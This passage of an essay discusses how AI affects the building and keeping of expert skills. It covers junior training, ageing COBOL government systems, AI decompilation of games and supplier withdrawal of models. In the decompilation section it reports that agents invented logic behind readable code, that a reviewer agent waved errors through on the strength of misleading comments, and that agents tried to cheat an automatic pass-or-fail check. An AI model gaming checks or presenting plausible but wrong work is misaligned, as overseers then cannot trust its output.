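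Juniors who do get jobs may have less to practise on. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how a developer used to fix an unfamiliar problem by searching for answers, reading explanations, comparing solutions and writing one she could justify. She learned from this without setting out to. An agent that goes straight to the solution removes that learning unless somebody designs it back in.

Surgery had the same problem earlier. Yao cites research by Beane showing that surgical robots let the senior surgeon do most of an operation alone, so trainees got less practice and some had to find their own ways to learn. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, AI improved the drafts of those who used it. When they later worked without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. The juniors' results were more often either good or poor, so AI may have helped some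 of them learn while doing the work for others.

Chess suggests that people can keep improving at something machines do better. Players who trained with chess computers gained about 11 rating points a year, according to another study in Yao's review. But contests ban computers, which gives players a reason to learn. A junior engineer who works with an agent has no such contest unless her employer creates one. Goedecke thinks engineers may have to spend 20% of their time studying their codebases, much as doctors take courses, because they will no longer learn enough on the job.

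### COBOL and the cost of scarce skills

Governments already depend on software that few people can maintain. Important government systems still run on COBOL, a business language from 1959. In July 2025 GAO, the US government's audit office, identified the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement out of 69 it had reviewed. They were between 23 and 60 years old, according to MeriTalk. Eight used outdated languages. The Treasury's two ran on COBOL and assembly, which a "dwindling number of people" have the skills to support.

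The US Internal Revenue Service keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in a system called the Individual Master File, which it has been trying to replace for well over a decade. GAO's *Information Technology* reports that the agency suspended two projects essential to the replacement and reassigned the staff, leaving no target date for work it had planned to finish by 2030. The system also connects to hundreds of other applications, according to GovExec (2026).

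The shortage is partly of COBOL skills and partly of knowledge about one system. GAO's figures don't separate the two, so they don't prove that the language is the main obstacle. A competent programmer can learn COBOL and still not know sixty years of tax rules or which of those other applications relies on an odd field in the file. The figures do show how slowly the problem becomes visible. Taxes still get collected, so an agency can put off replacing the system year after year while the people who understand it retire.

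AI should help with old code, but an employee told GovExec in April 2026 that managers were "shoving AI at us" without yet supplying the right tools. This is one person's view, and models have improved since then.

### AI can rebuild lost source code

Video games provide stronger evidence that AI can replace scarce expertise. Companies sell games as machine code and usually keep the source code secret, and sometimes they lose it. Hobbyists have spent years reconstructing this source code, a process they call decompilation. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, October 2026) reported that decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, was closing because AI had made the work so easy. The site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that decompiling a moderately sized game had once taken several people years.

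The most demanding form, matching decompilation, suits AI because every attempt has a definite result. For the payroll function that multiplies hours by 20, it would work like this:

1. The agent reads the machine code and guesses the source, perhaps int f(int a) { return 20 * a; }.
2. It compiles the guess with the compiler and settings that the original programmers used.
3. A tool compares the result with the original, byte by byte.
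4. If they differ, the agent changes its guess and tries again.

An agent can keep trying to decompile a function for hours without anyone checking its work, but it can also be told to stop. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis told agents to give up on a function after ten attempts without progress. A stronger model later solved five of seven functions that a weaker one had failed to solve.

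*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows what can happen without such a check. Three agents rebuilt a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their changes. After a month they had decompiled about 80% of it, and the game started and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic and left out other parts. The reviewer let the errors through because it relied on the explanations in the other agents' comments instead of comparing the code with the original.

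Heumann then added an automatic pass-or-fail check. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (Tom's Hardware) identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly. Models are also getting better at this kind of work. SRE-Bench tests how well they analyse programs without the source code. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the benchmark's problems at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

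TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that many of the agents' recent successes finished projects on which volunteers had already spent five or six years. People had also built the tools, including objdiff, a program published by Encounter that compares compiled code. Future agents may be able to build such tools themselves, but so far human experts have supplied much of what made the task easy to check.

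The guess above compiles to the same instructions as the original pay function, but nothing in those instructions shows that *a* means hours or why the rate is $20. Decompilation recovers what a program does, but the reasons have to come from elsewhere. *From Black Box to Blueprint* describes a team that used AI to work out what a business system with missing source code did, then checked the resulting specification with the system's administrators and users.

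People also learned low-level skills by decompiling games, but they have one less reason to learn decompilation now that AI can recover lost source code. In June 2026, jackpriceburns's *Show HN* introduced Decomp Academy, a course that teaches newcomers to turn a game's assembly back into C. Its creator had started with no experience of decompilation and almost none of C or assembly. Four months later, Encounter wrote that AI had broken the community side of the hobby, partly because people used AI to finish other people's projects without contributing to them.

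### When the model is unavailable or wrong

A company that relies on AI for this expertise also relies on the AI's supplier. As Lawfare reported in October, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, and a monthly payroll would have run once in those 19 days.

Most teams could have switched to an older model or to another company's. Based on estimates from Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, falling back from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, released four months earlier, would roughly double the rate at which changes break something. That is a much smaller setback than having to work by hand. A company can also keep its own copy of an open-weight model, whose developers publish the files needed to run it, and nobody can withdraw that copy.

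Falling back to a weaker model works only if that model can handle the code. If a team lets its codebase become so tangled that only the newest model can change it safely, losing that model for three weeks could stop all maintenance. Keeping the parts of a system separate therefore helps even a team that never intends to read the code, because more models and more people can then take over.

Nielsen's *Hook It Up to the Machine* compares a team that depends on AI to repair its software to a mechanic who looked at Nielsen's overheating family van on a road trip in the early 2000s. The mechanic found that the fan didn't run when the car was idling, but he didn't have the computer he needed to find out why. A dealer later traced the fault to a sensor. But because the mechanic knew what the fan was for, the family could finish the trip by keeping to roads where they could drive fast enough to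 cool the engine. Similarly, an engineer who can't repair a payroll fault without AI may still know enough to stop the bank transfers before they go out.

Switching models helps less when the first model is available but can't find its own mistake. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents told that verification had failed repaired only 28% to 60% of the tests they had just broken. A model from another company may succeed where the first one failed, but different companies' models share many mistakes, as with the programs that drew the wrong circle. The faults that no available model can fix are the ones Bainbridge expected to fall to people, who will need to have practised on easier problems.
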